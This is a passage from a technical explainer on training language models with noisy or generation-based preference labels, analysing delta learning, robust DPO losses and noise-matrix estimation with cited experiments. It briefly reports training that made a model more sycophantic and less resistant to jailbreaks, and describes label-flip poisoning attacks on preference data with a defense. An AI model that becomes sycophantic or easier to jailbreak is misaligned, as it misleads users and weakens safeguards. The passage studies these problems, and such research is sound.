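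The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. With unrelated errors, the student in the example reaches at most about 80.2%. The theorem can't explain the size of the 6.2-point gain in the Tülu experiment. If training continues for too long, the student ends up pointing along $v$, with an accuracy of 57%, which is worse than either teacher. The proof therefore relies on stopping training early. Yang and colleagues also found that too many steps of reinforcement learning made their models somewhat worse, though many things can cause that.

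### Errors shared within a model family

Two teachers from the same model family have probably learned from much of the same data, so their errors are unlikely to point in random directions. This violates the assumption behind the 90% figure, but the condition for improvement can still hold, because an error that both teachers make to the same degree cancels in $e_c - e_r$. Using teachers from the same family can even help, because more of their errors cancel.

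The danger comes from an error that is stronger in the better teacher and that the student also has. Suppose the error is a taste for long answers. Let $s$ be the size of this error in the student and $g$ the amount by which the stronger teacher has more of it. If the remaining errors are unrelated, the student in the example improves only if

$$0.096 > 0.81\,sg$$

or $sg < 0.12$. With $s = 0.3$ and $g = 0.5$, the product is 0.15 and the student gets worse. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because $s$ and $g$ describe a single shared direction instead of many random ones.

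A student can also become more accurate overall but pick up a fault, as Olmo 3 did when the delta-learning pairs made it more sycophantic. Geng and colleagues may have found another case in their safety tests. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted 57.6% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, while the 1.5B model resisted 71.1%. After the Tülu model was trained to prefer the larger model's responses, its resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%, although its average on the 11 benchmarks rose.

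Geng and colleagues attribute the drop in jailbreak resistance to the larger model's weakness, but this can't be the only cause. Llama 3.2 3B resisted more jailbreaks than the 1-billion-parameter version, yet training on data from that pair still lowered the Tülu model's resistance to 82.0%. Training on Tülu 3's judged data lowered it to 79.1%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the requests, which all these data sets shared, partly caused the drop.

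### When one pair of models is not enough

A later study, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller gains from labels based on model size. The researchers started with the preference data made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a language model had ranked responses from many models. They kept the requests but replaced every response, using one larger model for all the chosen responses and one smaller model for all the rejected ones. They trained six chat models with DPO for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs and tested them on seven benchmarks.

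The original data improved the average score of all six models, by 2.2 percentage points on average. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B lowered the scores of three models, and the overall average fell by 0.4 points. To check whether this pair of models was just a bad choice, Curci and colleagues trained four of the six models on data from four more pairs in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They also mixed responses from several models without a judge. The table shows the change in each model's average score, in percentage points.

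| Model trained | Original judged data | One pair (average of five) | Mostly the same models, mixed | Nine models, six of them new, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The results were no better for OLMo 2 1B, the model for which the requests had been collected. The original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the five single pairs lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

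Curci and colleagues explain the difference by features that give away which model wrote a response. Suppose a formatting feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and $p_r$ of the smaller one's. Someone who looked only at this feature, guessing when both responses had it or neither did, could identify the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

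For the "Thank you" marker in the earlier example, with shares of 0.9 and 0.2, that figure is 85%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change it. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses numbered lists more often in mathematics and less often in conversation, the two differences may cancel out, but a language model can easily distinguish the two subjects and learn a separate shortcut for each.

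When many models generate the responses, the feature is more common in the chosen response for some pairs and in the rejected one for others, so it predicts the label less accurately. In the theorem's terms, mixing models reduces $g$ while keeping the better responses' advantage. Mixing can't remove a feature that stronger models generally share, such as longer answers.

Several measurements fit this explanation. Curci and colleagues found that, during training, DPO's score favored the chosen response about 27 percentage points more often for single pairs than for the original data. The chosen response was the longer one in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B and 87% of pairs from Gemma 2, compared with 55% of the original pairs. Length can't explain everything, because the OLMo 2 pairs had no such imbalance and still gave small gains.

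They therefore looked at formatting in answers to school mathematics problems. A simple classifier used only 11 features, such as bold text and markers around the final answer. For an OLMo 2 pair, it ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can get, the figure was 100%.

None of this proves that formatting caused the poor results, because a training algorithm should also separate the responses more easily if one model is much better than the other. Curci and colleagues assume that the difference in quality stayed the same when they replaced the responses, but they had no reason to expect that from such different sets of models. The original data also involved a judge and more models, so the comparison changes two things at once.

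The fourth column of the table is a better test of variety alone, because it mixes responses from nearly the same models as the single pairs. This mix improved three of the four trained models, each by less than 0.4 points. The pool of nine kept three of the earlier models and added six new ones. It beat the first mix for three of the four trained models, perhaps partly because Curci and colleagues had sorted the nine into tiers by benchmark score. It still closed at most about two fifths of the gap between the single pairs and the judged data.

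Training settings may matter too. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data often damaged the models badly unless the learning rate was very low, which keeps a model close to where it started. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B at first made the Instella model less accurate, for a different reason. The model sends each token to a few of its many component networks, called experts. When the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, DPO with the same labels improved the model's responses without harming its reasoning.

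These results still conflict with the delta learning results. Geng and colleagues also trained an OLMo 2 model, but theirs had 7 billion parameters instead of 1 billion. Pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 it reached with OLMo 2's judge-labelled data. The larger student may have learned better from such pairs, or the Qwen 2.5 pairs may have had fewer obvious signs of which model wrote each response. On the Tülu requests, the chosen Qwen 2.5 responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, although a few endless repetitions by the smaller model could account for the difference. If a judge relabelled Curci and colleagues' single-pair responses, as GPT-4o did for Geng and colleagues, any remaining shortfall would have to come from the responses, the training settings, or errors that the judge shares with the size rule.

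## Do noise-robust losses repair the damage?

Noise-robust losses can limit the damage from random label errors, but they can't undo systematic ones. They change how strongly the labels as a whole influence the reward model, but correcting systematic errors requires knowing which kinds of pairs have wrong labels. When researchers flipped labels according to features such as length, some robust losses did worse than the ordinary loss.

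### Label smoothing

Write $L(y_c, y_r)$ for the ordinary loss on a pair, and $L(y_r, y_c)$ for the loss the same pair would have with its label reversed. Label smoothing assumes that every label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, and mixes the two losses accordingly:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,L(y_c, y_r) + \epsilon\,L(y_r, y_c)$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) reports that Eric Mitchell named the DPO version conservative DPO (cDPO) and that another group trained reward models with the same loss.

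The ordinary loss always falls as the chosen response's lead grows, but the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of $1-\epsilon$, and it rises if the lead grows further. At the running example's error rate of two in nine, the smoothed loss is lowest at a lead of $\log(7/2)$, or 1.25 points. The rise in loss beyond that point stops a large network from memorizing a wrong label and becoming certain of it.

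Smoothing weakens correct preferences too. If the observed posterior is $p$, the best prediction under the smoothed loss is

$$(1-2\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon$$

Smoothing uses the same formula that describes random flips, so it acts like a second round of them. Suppose careful judges always prefer one response, and flips reduce the observed posterior to 78%. The smoothed loss then teaches the model to predict 65%. The model still ranks the two responses correctly, but its margin is even further from the truth than it would be without smoothing.

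### The unbiased correction

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(y_c, y_r) - \epsilon\,L(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

They call the DPO version robust DPO (rDPO), and the same formula works for a separate reward model. To see why it undoes random flips, take a pair in which $a$ is truly better than $b$. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the label survives, and $a$ is the chosen response in the formula. With probability $\epsilon$ it flips, and the two losses trade places. The average is

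$$\frac{\big[(1-\epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2\big]L(a,b) + \big[\epsilon(1-\epsilon) - \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\big]L(b,a)}{1-2\epsilon} = L(a,b)$$

because $(1-\epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2 = 1-2\epsilon$. So the expected loss on the flipped labels equals the loss on the clean ones.

For example, if $a$ scores 2 points above $b$, the clean loss is 0.13. With $\epsilon = 2/9$, the corrected loss is −0.67 if the label is not flipped and 2.93 if it is, which averages to 0.13. But the two values differ by 3.6, and this difference grows in proportion to the score gap, so it takes many pairs for the average to get close to the clean loss.

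Chowdhury and colleagues also prove how close the trained parameters come to the ideal ones. For a model with $m$ parameters whose scores are linear in fixed features, trained on $n$ pairs, the error is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2\epsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

where $\beta$ is DPO's constant and $\gamma$ gets smaller as the model's preferences become more extreme. Flips multiply the bound by $1/(1-2\epsilon)$, so reaching the same bound takes $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, the same factor by which flips raise the ordinary loss's need for data. The correction restores the size of the margins, but it can't restore the information that the flips destroyed.

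The proof assumes that flips are random, that the developer knows their rate, and that the starting model's responses cover the relevant features well. For neural networks in general, the bound contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data.

During training, the correction adds a constant push of $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$ towards the recorded label of every pair. The ordinary push shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's lead in score grows, but the added push stays the same, at 0.4 for an error rate of two in nine. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the correction therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction on pairs with flipped labels. They accept this because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, but systematic errors can make wrong labels the majority for some kinds of pair.

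### Symmetric losses

Symmetric losses don't require an estimate of $\epsilon$. If $z$ is the chosen response's lead, a loss $\ell$ is symmetric when

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

for some constant $K$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = 1/(1+e^{z})$, for which $K = 1$. The ordinary loss is not symmetric, since the same sum is 1.39 at $z = 0$ and 2.25 at $z = 2$. Under random flips, the expected value of a symmetric loss is

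$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) + \epsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\epsilon)\,\ell(z) + \epsilon K$$

The flips rescale the loss and add a constant, and neither change moves the minimum.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies symmetric losses to preference pairs. It proves that, with unlimited data and the usual symmetric losses, the reward that minimizes the loss ranks all responses in their true order. A language model trained on such a reward then improves on its starting point. The scores still show which response is preferred, but no longer how strongly.

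Their analysis also covers flips that are more common in one direction. Suppose the first response is better in a share $\pi$ of the pairs. The label flips with probability $\epsilon_1$ if the first response is better and $\epsilon_2$ if the second is. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, because the score difference only changes sign. We can therefore swap a random half of the pairs without affecting training. Afterwards each position is equally likely to hold the better response, and the flip rate in both directions is

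$$\pi\epsilon_1 + (1-\pi)\epsilon_2$$

In Nishimori and colleagues' illustration, $\pi = 0.8$, $\epsilon_1 = 0$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.5$, which gives a rate of 10%.

This lemma seems to cover generation-based labels. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality, and labeling by model strength produces the same preferences. If GPT-4's response is always listed first and is better in 80% of pairs, then $\epsilon_1 = 0$, $\epsilon_2 = 1$, and the combined rate is 20%, well below half.

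But the lemma gives only an average error rate, and a symmetric loss keeps the right order only if the rate is below half for each pair of texts. The average is enough if the order of the two responses is unrelated to their content. When GPT-4 always comes first, the order depends on which model wrote each response, and this can be partly inferred from the text. For example, if the weaker model tends to win with short answers to simple questions, the wrong labels will cluster in such pairs. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes noise unrelated to the content of the pair, and that real preference data often violate this assumption.

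### What the losses do to the marker

In the running example, responses to the positive prompt are good somewhat more often and contain a stylistic marker much more often. Suppose a developer knows that two in nine labels are wrong and uses that figure as $\epsilon$. The table shows how strongly each loss would then favor the first response in a comparison. An ordinary reward model would learn the observed posterior.

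| Comparison | Observed posterior | Target with smoothing | Target with correction | Target with symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good marked over poor unmarked | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Marked over unmarked, equal quality | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 1 |
| Poor marked over good unmarked | 0.91 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1 |
| Good over poor, both marked or both unmarked | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1 |

None of the losses repairs the third row, the only one that needs it. Smoothing reduces the preference for the poor response from 91% to 73%. A model that gives each response a single score can't match all the smoothed targets exactly, but in the closest fit the poor marked response still leads by 0.8 points, down from 2.33.

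The smaller lead helps somewhat in DPO, where the size of the scores determines how far training moves the language model. In the earlier calculation, a model that started with half its responses good and half marked ended up with 78% good and 97% marked. With smoothing, it would end up with 58% good and 75% marked. Smoothing roughly halves the rise in the marker but removes most of the gain in quality.

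The correction makes the problem worse. Its target for the third row is

$$\frac{p-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon} = \frac{0.911-0.222}{0.556} \approx 1.24$$

which is not a probability. If two in nine labels really flipped at random, no observed posterior could exceed 78%, so a value of 91% contradicts the assumption. The loss can't detect the contradiction and treats the excess as extra evidence for the poor response. If that response leads by $d$ points, the average loss on such pairs is

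$$1.24\,\log(1+e^{-d}) - 0.24\,\log(1+e^{d})$$

For large $d$ this is roughly $-0.24d$, so a larger lead always lowers the loss. Across the whole data set, once the marker's weight is large, each further point lowers the average loss by about 0.26, and only early stopping or a limit on the scores would stop the weight from growing.

Training with a symmetric loss fits the reward model to the majority label in every comparison, so the model still scores the poor marked response higher. It can also make this preference harder to correct during training. Suppose the reward model already gives the poor marked response a lead of 2.33 points. Only the 9% of such pairs with correct labels provide evidence against that lead. Each of them produces a gradient of size 0.91 under the ordinary loss but only 0.08 under the sigmoid loss, which gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model.

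All of these losses fail because their target for a comparison depends only on the observed posterior and never falls as the posterior rises. The wrong preference in the third row has a posterior of 91%, while the right preference in the fourth has a posterior of 78%. Any such loss that reversed the wrong preference would therefore reverse the right one too. Separating them requires more information, such as an estimate of the error probability for each pair.

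### Tests with random flips

With unlimited data, the ordinary loss also works despite random flips in most cases, so these tests mainly show how well each loss works with limited data. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 pairs labeled by a sentiment classifier and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. When they also trained separate reward models and used them for reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels.

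Nishimori and colleagues did not find the same advantage for rDPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two common data sets, Anthropic's human-judged conversations and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's responses that GPT-4o-mini preferred to reference responses.

| Loss | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | Anthropic, no added flips | Anthropic, 40% flipped |
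|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 79.6 |
| cDPO | 60.2 | 54.4 | 84.3 | 79.7 |
| rDPO | 60.4 | 55.2 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Sigmoid | 63.3 | 60.7 | 85.8 | 82.1 |

Smoothing and the rDPO correction made almost no difference, even though both used the true flip rate. The rDPO result may be unreliable, however, because the paper's appendix gives the rDPO formula with a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus. The plus sign turns the loss into a rescaled version of smoothing. If the code had the same error, the experiment never tested the correction.

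Flipping 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback lowered the sigmoid loss's score by 2.6 points and DPO's by 4.8. But the sigmoid loss was already 3 points ahead without added flips, so either it handled errors in the original labels better or it has some advantage unrelated to noise.

In a simpler experiment, Nishimori and colleagues tested reward models directly. They trained an image network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred. With 40% of the labels flipped, the network identified the larger digit in 58.3% of new pairs after training with the ordinary loss and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. Without added flips, the figures were 89.8% and 91.2%.

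### Tests with flips that follow a pattern

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared flipping preference labels at random with flipping them based on response length. They chose the length-based flips so that the wrong labels taught a preference for shorter responses. They used three methods to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's human-judged pairs.

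One was ordinary DPO. Another was Dr. DPO, which comes from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) and uses distributionally robust optimization. Such methods consider a range of data distributions close to the observed one instead of taking the observed one at face value. The last was Cho and colleagues' own method, GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimization), which gives each pair its own weight in training:

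1. Find the small change to the model's parameters that most reduces the chosen responses' average lead in a batch of pairs.
2. Measure how much each pair's lead shrinks under that change, and call the result $\Gamma$.
3. Weight the pair by $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Gamma)$, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed constants, so that pairs with fragile leads count for less.

The table shows how often each trained model's score favored the chosen response in test pairs.

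| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
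| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length hurt DPO more than flipping 40% at random. Dr. DPO performed well with 10% flipped by length, but with more flipped it fell below both DPO and the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned some preferences backwards. This may be because a robust method can discount a few flipped pairs as exceptions, but once there are enough for it to learn a rule from them, it discounts the correctly labeled pairs that break the rule.

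GAPO's weights depend on more than the observed posterior, so the argument about the marker doesn't rule out an improvement. GAPO did best at every rate except the last, where it matched DPO. However, its weights are a weak guide to which labels are wrong. In a separate run with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were wrong, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth, so most of the labels GAPO discounted most heavily were correct. DPO also scored lower at 10% than at 20%, which suggests that differences of two or three points could be chance.

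Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested other robust losses on patterned flips. They built a model that computed each pair's flip probability from features such as response length, and reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded 80%. They adjusted this model to control the overall share of flips. The table shows accuracy on unflipped UltraFeedback test pairs. The ROPO loss mixes the ordinary and sigmoid losses.

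| Loss | Pythia-1B, no flips | Pythia-1B, 20% | Pythia-1B, 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, 20% | Llama 3.1 8B, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 75.2 | 65.7 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 75.8 | 66.6 |

None of these losses prevented the decline. With Pythia-1B, rDPO was the best of the four at a 20% flip rate but the worst at 40%, where it again fell below chance. This fits the calculation that the correction amplifies a systematic error, though it doesn't prove that the same mechanism caused the drop. Xu and colleagues' method, which infers an error probability for each pair, reached 70.8% and 78.9% at the 40% flip rate.

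The losses looked better when Xu and colleagues evaluated the models' responses. They trained Pythia-1B on HH_Golden, in which the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different distributions, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. Ties counted as half a win.

| Loss | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 10% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
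|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87% | 34% | 27% |
| cDPO | 88% | 57% | 49% |
| rDPO | 77% | 83% | 54% |
| ROPO | 71% | 81% | 49% |

This result may not carry over to generation-based data, even though the two responses in each pair also come from different distributions. In HH_Golden, the source of the responses almost always predicts the original label, so a flipped label breaks the pattern and a robust loss can learn to ignore it. In generation-based data, the source always determines the label, so wrong labels fit the pattern as well as correct ones, and the labels alone give a robust loss no way to detect the errors.

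An attacker who chooses which labels to flip creates a harder version of the same problem. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense that doesn't try to identify the flipped labels. It gives each pair the score

$$s = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x, y_c) - \psi(x, y_r) \rVert$$

where $\psi$ is a list of numbers representing a response's features. The score measures how much damage a flip could do, and it is the same whether or not the label has flipped. The defense deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, or reduces their influence in a gentler version.

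Trimming limits what a fixed number of malicious flips can achieve, but it would do little about the marker. Because the score ignores the label, trimming has the same limit as a filter on length difference, and with unlimited data the marker would generally keep its weight. Trimming could also discard some of the most reliable labels, because it removes the pairs with the greatest contrast first, and prompt-based labels were most reliable on pairs that strongly reflected their prompts.

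### The closest test on generation-based labels

All of these experiments flipped some existing labels to add noise. No published study appears to have compared the main robust losses on pairs labeled by prompt or model strength, with only the errors that this labeling produces.

The nearest equivalent involves a model that reads both images and text. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop such models from relying too much on one kind of input. They took chosen answers from an existing data set and generated rejected ones by having LLaVA-v1.5-7B answer questions with either the image or the text masked.

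These labels are wrong when an answer generated without the picture happens to be good. Asked the color of a bear, a model that can't see the picture may guess brown, which is right for most bears but wrong for a polar bear. The labels' error rate therefore depends on the question, and common facts produce more wrong labels than rare ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained on the new pairs with a loss that lies between the ordinary and sigmoid losses:

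$$\frac{1}{k}\big(1 - \sigma(z)^k\big)$$

This becomes the ordinary loss as $k$ approaches 0 and the sigmoid loss at $k = 1$. For a fixed $k$ between 0 and 1, the best prediction's odds are the observed odds raised to the power $1/(1-k)$. Setting $k = 0.5$ squares the odds, which would turn the marker's 91% into 99%.

Their method adjusts $k$ during training and uses a more robust loss when the chosen responses' average lead in a batch is small. They based this on 100 hand-checked examples, in which the mislabeled pairs generally had smaller leads. The rule could help when a masked answer closely resembles the chosen one. It would not help with the marker, because a poor marked response that wins its pair has a large lead, so the rule would treat that label as trustworthy.

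The resulting model showed about 19.5% less bias on one measure and 18.6% less on another than a model trained with DPO on the original data. The two models differ in both their training pairs and their loss, so the improvement could come entirely from the new pairs. A more informative experiment would train reward models on the same generation-based pairs with different losses, then test them on pairs in which the better response lacks the marker.

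## Can the error rates be estimated from the data?

A developer can estimate the error rate from the labels alone if the errors are random, but not if they follow a pattern. A pattern makes the wrong labels predictable, and methods that use only the labels treat predictable labels as correct. If someone judges a few hundred pairs, the developer can estimate the overall rate to within a few percentage points, and the judgments can also reveal the pattern.

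### The noise transition matrix

Put the two responses of each pair in random order and call them A and B. The true label is the better response, and the recorded label is the one that the data mark as chosen. The noise transition matrix gives the probability of each recorded label for each true one:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\epsilon_A & \epsilon_A \\ \epsilon_B & 1-\epsilon_B \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row applies when A is better, so $\epsilon_A$ is the probability that the data wrongly mark B as chosen. The second row applies when B is better. Because the order is random, the two error rates are equal on average, leaving one unknown, $\epsilon$.

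*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to train with a known matrix $T$. One, backward correction, multiplies the losses for the possible labels by the inverse of $T$. For preference pairs with a single error rate, this is the unbiased correction used in rDPO.

Forward correction changes the prediction instead. The reward model still estimates which response is truly better, but training compares the recorded label with the probability of *recording* that label. If $z$ is the chosen response's lead in score, the loss is

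$$-\log\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(z) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-z)\big]$$

With $\epsilon = 2/9$, the loss is 1.24 instead of the ordinary 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points below the rejected one, because the formula allows for wrong labels. The loss cannot exceed 1.50, however large the gap.

Both corrections produce the same model as clean labels would, given unlimited data, the right matrix and errors that do not depend on an example's content. In practice, accuracy depends heavily on the matrix. Patrini and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative after flipping 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. Its accuracy was 58.1% without correction. Forward correction raised this to 80.9% with the true matrix and 73.0% with a matrix estimated from the noisy labels.

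### Anchor points

The usual way to estimate the matrix is to use anchor points, which are examples whose true label is certain. If A is certainly better than B, any label that favors B is an error, so the probability of such a label equals the error rate. Patrini and colleagues prove that this method identifies the whole matrix if every class has at least one anchor point and the network predicts the recorded labels accurately.

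The anchor points can be estimated from the noisy data. Patrini and colleagues train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find the example the network assigns to it most confidently and use the network's predicted probabilities for that example as that class's row of the matrix.

If the most confident example is not a true anchor point, the estimated rate is too high. Suppose 20% of labels flip at random, and careful judges would split 90 to 10 even on the clearest pair. The less common label then appears on that pair with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9$, so the estimate is 26% instead of 20%. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) reduces this problem by using the anchor-point estimate only as a starting value and adjusting it while training the classifier.

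Some assumption of this kind is necessary because many different transition matrices can fit the same noisy labels, as *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains. With a single error rate $\epsilon$, every observed posterior must lie between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, so the most extreme posterior in the data limits how large $\epsilon$ can be. Any smaller $\epsilon$ fits equally well if the true preferences are less certain. Assuming that anchor points exist amounts to choosing the largest possible $\epsilon$. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) replaces that assumption with a different one, but still requires the matrix to be the same for every example.

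Without that requirement, the problem has no unique solution. Let $\eta$ be the probability that careful judges would prefer A, and $q$ the observed posterior. The formula for random flips, $q = (1-\epsilon)\,\eta + \epsilon\,(1-\eta)$, still holds, but $\epsilon$ now differs from pair to pair, so each pair gives one equation with two unknowns. In the running example, the labels favor a poor response with the marker over a good one without it 91% of the time. The data would be the same if the marked response were certainly better and 9% of the labels were wrong, or if it were certainly worse and 91% were wrong.

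Having several labels for the same example can help. *InstanT* (2023) restates a theorem that three independent, informative labels identify an example's matrix of error rates, while two do not. With two classes there are three unknowns, which are the two error rates and the probability that the true label is the first class. Two labels from the same noisy process give only two useful equations, one from how often each class appears and one from how often the labels agree, and a third label supplies the missing equation. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) explains that "informative" means the matrix has full rank, which excludes labels that are pure guesses.

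But the theorem identifies the matrix only up to a swap of the two true labels. Choosing between the two versions usually requires assuming that most labels are right, which is false for pairs in which only the poor response has the marker. Generation-based labeling also gives only one label per pair, since checking the record again returns the same answer.

*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) uses the labels of similar examples in place of repeated labels, assuming that close neighbors share a true label. In the running example, the closest neighbors of a mislabeled pair would mostly be pairs with the same arrangement of quality and marker, 91% of which would also be mislabeled.

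### Why predictable errors look like correct labels

In the running example, a good response is always better than a poor one, so every pair with one of each is an anchor point. The estimate still fails because the error rate differs between anchor points. The table shows the error rate a developer would estimate from each kind of pair by assuming that the more common label was right.

| Which response has the marker | Share of the more common label | Implied error rate | True error rate |
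|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good one | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Both or neither | 77.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Only the poor one | 91.1% | 8.9% | 91.1% |

The anchor-point method uses the most confident pairs, which are in the first row, so it estimates an error rate of 0.8% for the whole data set. The true rate is 22%. Patrini and colleagues often used the example at the 97th percentile of confidence instead of the most confident one, but that would not help here. First-row pairs make up 30% of the data, so the 97th percentile also falls among them.

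Correcting the loss with an error rate of 0.8% would barely change the reward. The estimated preference for a poor marked response over a good unmarked one would rise from 91.1% to 91.8%.

Methods that flag high-loss pairs have the same weakness, because they look for labels that contradict the trained model. If 22% of the labels were flipped at random, a perfectly trained reward model would contradict every wrong label on these pairs and none of the correct ones. With the marker, it contradicts only 28% of the wrong labels, the same ones that DLMA's relabeling corrects. It assigns each of the other wrong labels a probability of 91%.

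A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. It would next remove correct labels on pairs where the marker gives no advantage, because the model assigns those labels a probability of only 78%. The developer would have to discard all of them before reaching the remaining errors.

### Estimating the reliability of each label

Recent methods estimate how far to trust each source or each pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give every source $k$, such as an annotator, a reliability $\rho_k$, the probability that one of its labels is correct. Let $p$ be the current model's probability that the chosen response is truly better. Training alternates between two steps:

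1. Calculate the probability that each label is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\rho_k}{p\,\rho_k + (1-p)(1-\rho_k)}$$

2. Train on each pair with weight $w$ for the recorded label and $1-w$ for its reverse, then set each source's reliability to the average $w$ of its labels.

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the reliability update recovers each source's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. But a model that has learned the marker does not meet this condition. With a reliability of 0.9, their usual starting value, a wrong label that favors a poor marked response gets a weight of 0.99, while a correct label that favors the good unmarked response gets 0.47, which almost cancels its influence. If all the labels come from one source, a reliability of 100% fits the data perfectly.

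The method makes more sense for annotators who make different mistakes. On MultiPref, a data set labeled by 227 people, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1%. Cao and colleagues also added synthetic noise to copies of another data set, and their reliability estimates closely tracked the true values. A developer using generation-based labels could treat each pairing of models as a separate source. This might reveal a pairing whose labels are little more accurate than chance, but not a bias that all the pairings share.

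Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, allow every pair to have two flip rates, one for each possible true label. They show that weighting the labels can undo any such noise. If $g^+$ is the weight of a label favoring A and $g^-$ that of a label favoring B, the weights must satisfy

$$\log\frac{g^+}{g^-} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

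Suppose careful judges would prefer the poor marked response only 10% of the time, while the labels favor it 91% of the time. A label favoring it should then count about one ninety-third as much as a label favoring the good response. This weighting would correct the reward, but calculating it requires $\eta$, which can't be determined from the labels.

Qu and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose the weights, aiming for the language model to prefer the same response after the request is machine-translated into Chinese and back. This could discourage preferences that depend on accidental wording in the request. It doesn't discourage reliance on the marker, because the responses stay the same and a model that always prefers "Thank you" is consistent.

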